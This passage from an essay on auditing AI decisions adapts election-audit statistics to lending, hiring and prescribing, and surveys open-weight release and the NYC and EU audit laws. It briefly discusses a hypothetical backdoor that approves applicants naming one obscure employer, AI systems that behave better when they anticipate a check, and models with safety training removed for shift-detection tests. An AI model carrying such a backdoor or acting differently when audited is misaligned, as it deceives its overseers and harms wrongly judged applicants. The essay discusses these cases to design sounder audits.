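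The physicians' reviews are weaker evidence than the opinion of a doctor who has seen the patient, because the physicians rely on photographs and answers that Nolla's app collected. If the app drops a patient's answer about an allergy, the reviewer may also approve the unsuitable cream. Later reports of side effects, or an examination by another doctor, would provide evidence from outside the app.

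Pharmacies could help auditors check that Nolla's list of cases is complete. An auditor could compare the list with pharmacies' own records of the prescriptions they fill, which Nolla can't change later. But neither these records nor a sample of prescriptions would include people who used the app and received no prescription, some of whom may have needed treatment.

Privacy rules complicate such comparisons. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows the company to share data with state-vetted outside auditors to validate its results statistically, but data about individual patients must not identify them. Auditors can calculate rates from such data, but they can't match a record to a pharmacy's copy or ask the patient about it unless each record has a code that someone they trust can trace.

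Corrections also become harder as the pilot goes on. At first, physicians can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. Later, a patient may have applied the wrong cream for days or weeks before a physician reviews the case. That delay is tolerable for mild acne, which Nolla says it chose partly for its low risk, but not for a drug that can do lasting damage within a day. With a 10 percent sample, a physician who finds a mistake can help that patient, but up to nine similar patients outside the sample may keep using the wrong treatment. A rule borrowed from risk-limiting audits would require physicians to review more cases, and eventually all of them, if the sample contained too many mistakes.

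### Loans and jobs that people did not get

Nolla's physicians can at least ask a patient whether a cream worked, but a bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Kroll and colleagues observe that lenders can't measure credit risk directly, so they estimate it from facts such as income and credit history. Kroll and colleagues also note that applicants who know which facts matter may try to change them, making those facts less useful to the lender. Publishing a loan model's weights therefore calls for caution, since applicants could use them to search for the answers that win approval.

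The missing outcomes can leave the error rate almost entirely open. Suppose the bank received 30,000 applications, approved 20,000 and rejected 10,000, and that 5 percent of the approved applicants failed to repay. If a right decision means approving the people who would repay, the bank wrongly approved 1,000 people. It wrongly rejected somewhere between none and 10,000:

lowest error rate = 1,000 / 30,000 ≈ 3 percent

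highest error rate = (1,000 + 10,000) / 30,000 ≈ 37 percent

Checking the approved loans won't narrow this range. The bank could narrow it by approving a random 500 of the people it would otherwise have rejected and seeing how many repay. But this could take years and cost the bank money, and borrowers who can't repay may end up worse off than if the bank had turned them down. Records from other lenders are cheaper and show how some rejected applicants managed loans they got elsewhere, but those people may have been more likely to repay than the other rejected applicants, and their loans may have had different terms.

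Complete repayment records could show that a bank is too strict with a group of applicants, but not whether a particular rejection was a mistake. An applicant with only an even chance of repaying may repay by luck, so one person's repayment is poor evidence that the bank should have approved the loan.

Auditors can more easily test whether the bank applied its own policy correctly to the true facts. Loan officers who haven't seen the model's recommendations could reassess a random sample of rejected applications using the original documents. They would catch the misread pay slip but wouldn't discover that the policy was too harsh, so the bank shouldn't advertise their findings as proof that its rejected customers were bad risks.

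Employers have the same problem because they see the work only of the people they hire. Their evidence is also worse, since managers' opinions of an employee's work are less objective than a record of loan payments. Hiring a random sample of rejected candidates would be expensive, but an employer could have interviewers meet a random sample of those the AI screened out, mixed with candidates it passed, without telling the interviewers which were which. If the interviewers liked both groups equally, the screening would be adding little by their standards. But this audit would compare the AI's choices with interviewers' judgment rather than with how well people do the job.

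### Advice with no agreed right answer

Suppose the bank also lets customers ask the model whether they should pay off a credit card or build up savings. Two good financial advisers might give different but reasonable answers. Jamroga and colleagues allow for elections with more than one valid result, for example when officials break a tie by chance. But election rules determine which results are valid, and nobody can write down every acceptable answer to a question about savings.

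Companies often have a second AI model grade the first one's answers, since it can grade thousands of them cheaply. This reintroduces software dependence into the audit. If both models learned the same outdated tax rule from the web, the second will give the wrong advice a good grade, and anyone who looks only at the grades will miss the error. Adding grading models from other companies helps less than adding proof checkers, because the other companies' models may have learned from the same web pages.

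Lean's checkers are software too, but they apply exact, published rules, so a skeptic can write another checker and compare the results. No one can write a second judge of good advice this way, because good advice has no exact rules. AI auditors also miss things that a person would catch, as the agent working alone did in Anthropic's auditing game.

The bank can still use an AI judge if it audits the judge like a ballot scanner. The judge grades every answer, and human experts grade a random sample without seeing the judge's grades. Confidence in the result comes from the experts' grades, and the judge only saves them from grading every answer. This method fails where the experts disagree with one another, because they can't say whether the judge was wrong.

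For such questions, auditors can test narrower claims. They can check whether the model quoted the card's actual interest rate, did its sums correctly, mentioned the fee for early repayment and referred to a law that exists. Each has a right answer that they can look up without asking another model. The answers could pass all these checks and still be bad advice for a particular customer, so the bank should claim only that the facts in them are accurate.

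### Where the comparison with elections fails

A ballot audit covers a fixed set of ballots and a question known in advance, but an AI system keeps receiving new cases, and its operator may keep changing it. Kroll and colleagues mention systems that update themselves after every decision, so that any published description is immediately out of date. An audit of last year's loans covers only those loans. If the bank changes models, or a recession brings in different applicants, last year's error rate may no longer hold. People rarely use a ballot audit to predict how well machines will count the next election, but a bank's customers mostly want to know how it will treat them in the future.

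Errors in a bank's decisions about applicants also don't cancel out the way errors in a vote count can. Misreading ten ballots in favor of each candidate doesn't change who wins, but wrongly approving ten applicants doesn't help ten others who were wrongly rejected. A sample of decisions can support a claim about the error rate, but it will probably miss a backdoor that approves a handful of people who list one obscure employer. An audit could correctly find a very low error rate for a year in which an insider used that backdoor to steal millions.

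An AI system can also do many kinds of harm. The loan model might reject qualified people, treat women worse than men, reveal one customer's data to another or invent a reason for a rejection. Auditors can sample only for harms that someone has thought of, and they need a separate definition of a right result for each one, and often separate records. Income documents, for example, don't help auditors find a leak of private data.

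Some harms leave no record. If a bank's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that she wouldn't qualify for a mortgage and she never applies, she won't appear even in a complete list of the bank's decisions. Elections have a similar gap, since a voter who gives up in a long line leaves no ballot for auditors to count. The gap is larger for AI systems that talk to millions of people about almost anything. Keeping every conversation would help, but it would considerably reduce privacy, and the transcripts still wouldn't show what people did afterward.

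People may also fail to connect a visible harm with the software that caused it. Kroll and colleagues describe a radiation therapy machine with a subtle software bug that caused six accidents and three deaths. Overconfident engineers and operators did not recognize the problem even after several accidents. Testing a system before release is often the better protection against rare, severe or unrecorded harms like these, and published weights help with such testing.

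Auditing AI decisions is easier than auditing an election in one respect, because the people affected can help check the records. Voters must not be able to prove how they voted, so that nobody can buy or coerce their votes. This is why investigators in Sarasota could not ask 18,412 people what they had meant to do. A bank, however, knows who its applicants are and can give each one a copy of the facts it used. An applicant whose income was wrongly recorded as $14,000 can then send in the pay slip again.

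## How many results an auditor must check

An auditor with trustworthy records must still decide how many to check. For a claim about an error rate, the calculation is almost the same as in a ballot audit. Suppose the bank promises that fewer than 2 percent of the 10,000 applications it rejected last year deserved approval under its written policy. Loan officers can check any rejection against the applicant's original documents. If the true rate is far below 2 percent, they will probably need to check only a few hundred rejections.

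### A bet on the next file

The auditors first assume that the promise is false, meaning that at least 2 percent of the rejections were wrong. The imaginary gambler from the ballot audit, who starts with one dollar, now bets against this assumption. Before the auditors draw each file at random, the gambler stakes three-quarters of their current money on the rejection being right. If exactly 2 percent were wrong, right rejections would outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so a winning bet at fair odds would earn one forty-ninth of the stake. Each correct rejection therefore increases the gambler's money by 0.75/49, or about 1.5 percent, while each wrong one cuts it to a quarter of what it was.

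The auditors set the stake using their guess at the system's true error rate, here 0.5 percent. A correct result is 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153, times as likely at that rate as at 2 percent. An error is 0.005/0.02, or 0.25, times as likely. Each result multiplies the gambler's money by the matching ratio, as with the evidence in the ballot audit.

If 2 percent of the rejections were wrong, the average multiplier would be:

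0.98 × (0.995/0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 1

The gambler would then break even on average, and would lose money on average at any higher error rate. As in the ballot audit, the auditors confirm the promise only if the gambler reaches twenty dollars, so a false promise has at most a 5 percent chance of passing. *RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) bases election audits on Ville's inequality, the theorem behind this limit.

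Because the limit covers the whole audit, the auditors can look at the total after every file. They can also change the stake between draws, as long as they base it only on files they have already seen.

An ordinary test doesn't allow this. The auditors could decide in advance to check 149 rejections and confirm the promise if all were right, because a system with a 2 percent error rate would pass slightly less than 5 percent of the time. But a system with an error rate of only 0.5 percent would fail more than half the time, and the bank would want another try. With two tries, a false promise would have almost a 10 percent chance of passing, and with ten tries about 40 percent. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested this kind of repetition on loan, census and insurance data in *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023). Retesting after each new batch gave far more false alarms than the test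 was meant to allow. Correcting for the repetition removed most of the excess false alarms but usually made the test slower than betting.

### How long the loan audit takes

If the auditors find no errors, the gambler reaches twenty dollars after 198 files:

1.0153¹⁹⁸ ≈ 20

A system with a true error rate of 0.5 percent has a 37 percent chance of producing about 200 correct results in a row. Each error divides the money by four, and it takes about 91 more correct results to make up the loss.

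| Wrong rejections found | Correct rejections needed | Total files |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 198 | 198 |
| 1 | 289 | 290 |
| 2 | 380 | 382 |
| 3 | 472 | 475 |

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, which makes it easy to work out the average length. At a true error rate of 0.5 percent, the logarithm of the gambler's money grows on average by:

0.995 × ln(0.995/0.98) + 0.005 × ln(0.25) ≈ 0.0082 per file

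It has to reach ln(20), or about 3, which takes about 370 files on average. At half an hour per file, that is 185 hours of work. The work would take about as long if the bank had rejected ten million people.

The audit can take much longer if the auditors have guessed wrong. If the true error rate is 1 percent, the bank has kept its promise comfortably, but a gambler who stakes three-quarters of the money each time loses too much on each error. Smaller stakes are slower for a very good system and much faster for a fairly good one:

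| True error rate | Average files, staking three-quarters | Staking half | Staking a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 370 | 450 | 830 |
| 1% | 2,550 | 960 | 1,390 |
| 1.5% | May never finish | May never finish | 4,300 |

Auditors who don't want to guess the right stake can split the first dollar among several gamblers with different stakes and add up their winnings. The combined game is still fair, so the threshold stays at twenty dollars. Waudby-Smith and colleagues recommend this for elections without reliable reported totals, putting most of the money on the stakes that suit close races.

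These averages assume that auditors return each file before drawing the next. With the method in *RiLACS*, auditors instead set ballots aside and recalculate the odds from what must remain in the pile, which saves work when the sample is a large part of the total. In an illustration using Canada's 2019 election results, about 160 of 63,708 ballots were enough to confirm the winner in the district of Waterloo.

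### Who gets the benefit of the doubt

In the loan audit, the auditors assume the bank's promise is false until they have enough evidence to confirm it. Chugg and colleagues use the same mathematics but presume the system is fair until the evidence suggests otherwise. Their gambler bets that the system treats two groups differently. The auditor takes one decision from each group, perhaps a man's and a woman's, and the gambler wins or loses according to the difference. If the system treats both groups equally on average, the gambler can't expect to profit, so a large gain is evidence of unfairness. As in a close election, a small gap takes more checking to detect, and halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed.

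If such an audit stops early because the budget runs out, the system is still presumed fair, even though the auditor may have checked too few decisions to find a problem. That is reasonable when the auditor is making an accusation. But a bank that advertises a low error rate is asking people to rely on that claim, so the bank should bear the burden of proof.

Tests of language models use both presumptions. In *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025) presume that a hosting company is honest. Hosts charge by the token, and a dishonest one could bill "Morocco" as three tokens when the model produced it as one. The auditor compares each bill with the number of tokens the model would typically use for that text. In experiments, this test exposed dishonest hosts within about 70 answers, with at most a 5 percent chance of accusing an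 honest one. To calculate the typical number of tokens, the auditor needs the model's next-token probabilities, which anyone can compute from published weights.

*GateAudit* (Panda, 2026) more closely resembles an election audit. It tries to find which of several AI agents completes the most tasks, without having to run every agent on every task to the end. Short trial runs produce a provisional winner, much as voting machines produce a provisional count. The auditor then completes randomly chosen runs until there is enough evidence for a winner. To avoid relying on a single guess about how much to stake, the method divides its betting money equally among stakes of 25, 50, 75 and 85 percent. It avoided 54 to 87 percent of the remaining runs in the most favorable settings, but as little as 7 percent when the trial runs were very short. In a live test, it saved about 20 percent of the computing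 time.

### Failures too rare to sample

A gambler who stakes everything on every file gets rich fastest if there are no errors and loses everything at the first one. This is the 149-file test again, and it leads to a simple rule for failures that nobody has yet seen. A system with failure rate *p* gets *n* cases right in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* randomly chosen cases without a failure:

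95 percent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/*n*

The rule is only approximate for small samples. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), which tests whether language models can produce words they seem to know, gives an upper bound of about 14 percent after 20 failed attempts, slightly below the 15 percent from the formula. For rare failures the approximation is excellent, but the number of cases becomes very large:

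| Failure rate to rule out | Cases needed, all without failure | Work at half an hour per case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | Nine months for one person |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 | 75 years |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 7,500 years |

At 10,000 rejections a year, the bank would need 30 years to produce the 300,000 cases in the second row. An audit designed to tolerate one failure would need about 474,000 cases.

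Computers can check some results much faster than people can, but confirming a very low failure rate still takes a great many results. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) takes its name from a success rate of 99.999 percent, or one failure in 100,000. Some of the models it tested had no failures on certain types of question in 100,000 runs. By the rule above, this excludes only failure rates higher than about 1 in 33,000.

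A failure rate of one in 100,000 may still be far too high. At that rate, a system that handles a million cases a day would fail ten times daily. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, large-scale use can make unlikely events practically certain. If a single failure could kill many people, auditors would have to rule out rates so low that they could never collect enough cases. Because those cases would come from real use, the first failure they found would already have done its damage. Audits of results therefore can't show that a system is safe from catastrophic failures. Developers have to rely on testing before release and on limits to what the system can do by itself.

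Auditors can check fewer results if they know where failures are likely. Suppose a serious failure happens only when a pay slip is in a foreign language, and 1 percent of applicants submit one. An overall rate of 1 in 100,000 would then be 1 in 1,000 among these applicants, and 3,000 files without a failure would be enough to rule it out. This is enough only if the failure can't happen with other applicants, because ruling out the same number of failures among the other 99 percent would still take almost 300,000 files.

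*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* found that failures tend to concentrate on particular inputs, which makes targeted sampling worthwhile. To estimate the overall error rate from such a sample, auditors have to give less weight to the kinds of file they checked more often. Chugg and colleagues show that betting still works with these weights. But a rarely sampled file carries a large weight, so the gambler has to make smaller bets. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) found that choosing every question with equal probability sometimes worked better than more elaborate schemes.

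Other researchers extrapolate from common failures to rare ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) first estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful answer. It then uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to forecast once-in-a-century floods, to predict how high that likelihood would be for the worst question in a much larger set. It used 30 percent of 7,725 questions to forecast risks for the rest, but the full set consisted of 25 paraphrases of each of 309 questions. An earlier paper with a similar approach, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), expresses the hope that past questions will resemble future ones. Neither approach would predict a backdoor that approves any applicant who lists one obscure employer, because the answers to other applications would contain no sign of it.

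### What can break the guarantee

The 5 percent risk limit covers only bad luck in the draw. If applicants' receipts show that the bank rejected 10,100 people but it has files for only 10,000, auditors cannot work out from the existing files what happened to the other 100. Karov and Naor describe a repair for elections that adds imaginary invalid ballots to make up the difference. The bank's auditors can likewise add 100 empty files to the list and count each one they draw as an error. Even if only 0.5 percent of the existing files contain errors, the combined rate is then about 1.5 percent, and an audit that stakes three-quarters of the money may never finish. The repair protects the public by counting missing files against the bank, which gives the bank a good reason to keep its files. It can be used only if someone knows how many files are missing.

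Auditors also make mistakes. If they overlook a quarter of wrong rejections, a true error rate of 2.4 percent will look like 1.8 percent. The bank can measure how many they miss by mixing files with known errors into the sample without telling the auditors which they are. If they miss no more than a quarter, they can test for an apparent rate of 1.5 percent instead of 2 percent. With the same guess of 0.5 percent, the shortest possible audit then grows from 198 files to 297. Auditors can also hurt an honest bank by objecting to good decisions. Wrongly objecting to just 1 percent of them can raise an apparent error rate of 0.5 percent to 1.5 percent, so auditors need to recheck every supposed error.

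AI judges can reduce the cost of careful human review. In *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), several AI judges assess every case, and people check some of the cases. Each case starts with the same chance of a human check, and the method then adjusts these chances based on earlier results. The auditor can still stop at any time without weakening the statistical guarantee.

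When auditors are checking a promise about the current system, they should start again with one dollar for each new version of the model, and the bank has to tell them when it makes a change. If 150 of the 198 correct results came from the old version, the other 48 would have turned the gambler's dollar into only about two. An update doesn't affect an audit of last year's decisions, because the list includes whatever each version decided.

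Auditors can also test for changes the bank hasn't announced. Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe one such test in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. It gives the same prompts to the approved model and the current one, scores the answers and uses a statistical method based on betting to check whether the scores differ. The researchers removed the safety training from three open-weight models and saved ten altered versions of each. For one of the three, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80 percent of the time, using up to 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5 percent. The auditor needs the approved version for comparison, and published weights guarantee access to it.

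The applicants may change even if the model doesn't. In a recession, the bank may see many people with irregular incomes, whom its system handles badly. The only real fix is to keep auditing. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) finds that even a low rate of continued checks can work, though it takes longer to reveal a problem. The paper also finds that once test scores no longer predict real results, a company can't keep its promised success rate by looking at the scores alone.

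Continued audits need a different kind of bet, because a gambler who keeps betting that a system is failing during a long period when it works well will lose almost all the money and then need many errors to win it back. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, solve this by reserving some of the money for a new bet at every case, so that a bet placed when the system starts failing has no earlier losses to recover.

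A good average can also hide a badly treated group. Suppose 300 of the bank's 10,000 rejections came from one district and 30 of those were wrong. The district's error rate would be 10 percent, but those errors would add only 0.3 percentage points to the bank's overall rate. A sample of 370 files would include about 11 from the district, probably with one error. To catch the problem, the bank would have to make a separate promise for each district, and the auditors would have to check each one. With 20 districts, at 370 files each, they would be reading most of the files. They would not have to tighten the risk limit, though. As Waudby-Smith and colleagues explain for races with several candidates, a false overall claim passes only if every part of it passes, including a part that is false.

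This works for groups that someone has thought to list. Zhou and colleagues study auditors who search for weak spots as they go. In one test, they used an AI system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as their housing, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human readers 88 percent of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent depending on the category. An auditing program that had not been told the categories learned to concentrate on the worst ones. But when Zhou and colleagues used weaker, preplanned searches on systems with a known weakness, the systems often passed. A pass means only that the particular search found nothing. Auditors who use the method must also choose a minimum group size. Zhou and colleagues chose 5 percent of cases in their experiments, which is too large to catch the one obscure employer.

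A system may behave better when it predicts a check. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Audits of real decisions have a good defense that tests before release lack, because auditors can choose files at random after the bank has committed to all its decisions. Neither the bank nor the model can then predict which files they will choose. Targeted sampling weakens this defense if the system can learn which kinds of case auditors prefer, so every case should keep some chance of selection. The bank can also use a better system for one year if it knows that auditors will examine only that year's decisions, which is another reason to keep auditing.

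### When the evidence falls short

A ballot audit that can't confirm the winner ends in a full hand count. The bank's auditors could likewise read all 10,000 files, which would take one person about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of work. Waudby-Smith and colleagues note that election officials may switch to a full count at any time, for any reason, without increasing the risk of confirming a wrong result. The same applies to the bank's auditors, so they can start a full review as soon as they see the gambler's money shrinking.

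If the first gambler fails to reach twenty dollars, the promise may still be true, because the sample may have been unlucky. To tell whether the system is bad, the auditors can add a second gambler who bets that more than 2 percent of the rejections are wrong. This gambler might double the money on every error and lose about 2 percent of it on every correct result. If the true error rate were 4 percent, the second gambler would reach twenty dollars after about 380 files on average, and the auditors could declare the promise broken. Zhou and colleagues use a similar pair of opposing bets and show that the risk limit needs no adjustment, because at most one of the two assumptions being tested can be true.

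An auditor can't always read every result, because a chatbot may have given millions of answers or the bank may still be rejecting people during the review. The bank should then suspend the system and have loan officers decide new applications until it has found and fixed the cause. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* describes an automatic version, in which a company returns to its previous system once the evidence of a problem passes a threshold. Suspension is more urgent when the system can do irreversible harm than when the bank can correct its mistakes later.

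The bank can also withdraw its promise and make a weaker one. Suppose the auditors have drawn 500 files and found six errors, which leaves the gambler betting against an error rate of 2 percent or more with only 44 cents. If the gambler had instead made the same three-quarters bets against a rate of 3 percent or more, at the fair odds for 3 percent, he would have just over twenty dollars. The auditors can therefore confirm that the error rate is below 3 percent. Waudby-Smith and colleagues call a range of rates updated this way, as results come in, a confidence sequence. If the auditors fixed the betting rule in advance, they may choose the figure after seeing the results, because the 5 percent limit covers all the possible rates together. If the bank has lost too many of its files, even the weaker promise will fail, and the bank should stop advertising an error rate.

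## Who holds the records and who can correct the errors

The loan audit was simple in that a single bank held all the files and could reopen any decision. A popular model may serve thousands of businesses, and who holds the records of its results depends on how the developer released it.

### Three ways to run the same model

Suppose fifty lenders screen applicants with the same model. If the developer keeps the weights private and runs the model itself, every application passes through the developer's computers. If it publishes the weights, the lenders can pay competing hosts to run the model or run it on their own machines.

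| | Closed model served by its maker | Open-weight model served by many hosts | Open-weight model run privately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the list of cases | The maker has all the requests and answers, unless it has agreed to delete them; each lender has its own files | Each host has some of the requests; each lender has its own files | Only the lender |
| Who can be compelled to show it | The maker and each lender | Each host and each lender separately, some of them possibly abroad | The lender, if a regulator knows that it uses the model |
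| Who can fix a fault everywhere | The maker | Nobody, since each host decides whether to install a corrected version | Nobody, since each lender repairs only its own copy |

The maker's records show the model's inputs and outputs, but not whether an applicant really earned $41,000. The lender has the pay slip in all three arrangements, so an outcome-based audit of one lender works in much the same way whichever arrangement the lender chose. The lender can also reverse a wrongful rejection without changing the model.

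The differences appear when a fault affects many lenders. Suppose fifty lenders each handle 2,000 applications a year, and the model wrongly rejects one applicant in 10,000 for the same odd reason. That makes about ten such rejections a year, but about 41 lenders will have none, eight will have one, and perhaps one will have more, so hardly anyone could notice a pattern. A maker that saw all 100,000 applications might notice it if lenders reported the decisions they later reversed. With open weights, someone would have to persuade the fifty competing lenders to pool their complaints.

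### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor its use, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer loses these powers over any downloaded copy. Other people can retrain that copy, merge it with another model, connect it to tools and upload the result for others to alter again. Nobody has to test these versions before using them.

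Fixes spread unevenly for the same reason. Tse and colleagues note that the host of a closed model can install a fix for all its customers at once, but a fix to an open-weight model works only where users adopt it. They also warn that when many applications rely on a few models, one flaw can cause failures in all those applications at once.

Open release gives outsiders access that no company can withdraw, but it also makes faulty copies permanent. A researcher might prove that a model misjudges certain applicants and still have no way to reach everyone who runs it. A lender with good records can correct its own decisions, but across all the copies the situation resembles weak software independence, in which people can detect an error but can't correct it.

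Developers have partial remedies. Tse and colleagues suggest monitoring altered versions that people host publicly, sharing warnings about incidents, and marking the weights so that investigators can trace a copy to its source. A determined user can remove the marks, however. Websites that distribute models can also set conditions for access, but license restrictions often disappear when someone uploads an altered version, and a website that removes a faulty model can't delete the copies people already have.

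Licenses are hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the license prohibited this. It adds that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI acknowledges that developers can't easily monitor open-weight models after release. The code calls for developers to focus on safeguards before release and on telling later users about the risks.

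A developer can also delay publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave its GLM-5.3 model to vetted security partners, then opened it to more users through its own service, and published the weights last. Until then, it could still correct a fault for everyone. The delay is most useful for faults that testers or early users can find quickly. It would help little with a lender's mistakes that come to light only when borrowers repay or default.

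### Why some users want their own copy

Microsoft and the other supporters of open weights who signed the July 2026 letter reasonably reply that many teams can find and repair flaws in released weights. They argue that relying on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure". They also stress that customers can keep control of their own data and adapt a model to their needs.

Suppose a lender discovers that its model gives lower scores to applicants who write in Spanish. If the lender has the weights, it can retrain its copy and run last year's applications through both versions to find people it may have wrongly rejected. A regulator can download the original weights and test them for the same fault. A lender that uses a closed model has to ask the maker to fix it and wait. By the time the fix arrives, the maker may have withdrawn the version used for the disputed decisions.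 The maker may also refuse to show outsiders its records, and then having them all at one company does little to help those outsiders.

This reply is convincing for lenders that have the staff to fix the problem and want to fix it. Tse and colleagues accept that the benefit "is not automatic", because people need the skills and coordination to act on what they find. A small lender may never hear about the fault, and another may ignore it because the repair costs money. Still, a law can require records from whoever makes the decisions, whatever model they use, so scattered records are not a strong argument for keeping weights secret. Several laws already require evidence about results, but it has proved difficult to get.

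### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. They risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

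The auditor doesn't need the tool's weights or code. For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates what share of each group it selected, then divides each share by that of the most successful group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women:

impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

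US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. For tools that score candidates, the auditor counts how many in each group scored above the median, even if an employer interviews only the top tenth. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audit tests only whether the tool favors some groups over others, so a tool that picked people at random would do well.

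*Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The investigators couldn't tell how many of the other employers had broken the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule people. An employer whose recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may be exempt. Nobody outside the companies knows which tools are in use, so the city has nothing like a ballot manifest.

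Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over more than a year looking for audits and found 44 reports containing 116 of them. These covered about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They knew of no public collection maintained by the city. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had saved a proper copy.

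The evidence in the reports was often weak. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules call for data from a tool's actual use, but leave auditors to work out how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Three-quarters of the reports used such data, and another 16 percent used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real records. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the results could not show how the tool treated applicants.

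Auditors may combine real data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues thought that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington likely shared results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. A rejected applicant at one of these companies couldn't tell how much of the audit's data came from that company.

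Missing information was an even more common problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the ratios. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 people had applied without stating their sex. If all of them were women, the tool might have selected none of them or all of them:

lowest selection rate for women = 40 / (100 + 50) ≈ 0.27

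highest selection rate for women = (40 + 50) / (100 + 50) = 0.60

Dividing these by the men's rate of 0.50 gives impact ratios of about 0.53 and 1.2. The reported figure of 0.8 is therefore consistent with either a large disadvantage or an advantage. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, 28 percent of the ratios would be below 0.8. Even without adjusting for missing applicants, 53 percent of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8.

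The city did little to find such problems. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had found one problem in the 32 published bias audits it reviewed, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

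Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a division for research and data analysis. It lists automated decisions among the department's early priorities. The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which may help the department get the hiring records behind a published summary. Both law firms advise companies on compliance, so they have a reason to emphasize the risk, but the increases in budget and staff are real.

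Local Law 144 shows that officials can demand evidence about results without seeing a model's weights. It also shows that they learn little if employers decide whether the law applies, choose the data and pay the auditor, and nobody checks the reports properly.

### Researchers' access to data in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act places the strictest duties on platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must assess risks to elections, public health and fundamental rights, undergo independent audits, explain their algorithms to regulators and give researchers access to data (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover.

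On December 5, 2025, the European Commission fined X 120 million euros. It had opened the investigation two years earlier, Chan (2025) reports in *EU fines Elon Musk's X 120 million euros*. One of the three violations concerned researchers. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* that researchers could no longer collect data independently and that X's procedure for requesting it was full of obstacles, which hindered research into several risks in the EU. The Commission gave X 90 working days to fix the problem.

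*Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out. Researchers may therefore not get proper access until January 2027, more than three years after the investigation began. X is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government says it will support the challenge, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Meanwhile, X published much of its ranking code, so outsiders could read part of the system's rules while still waiting for platform data.

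AI services are starting to come under the same rules. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that its search function must now undergo independent audits and provide access to data. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) gives the end of December as the deadline, so there are no results yet.

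A threshold based on the size of a service works better for closed models than for open ones. OpenAI reported 159.1 million users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU. If the same number of people used an open-weight model through fifty equally popular services, each would have about 3.2 million users, far below the threshold of 45 million. None would have to undergo the audits, even if the same fault affected them all.

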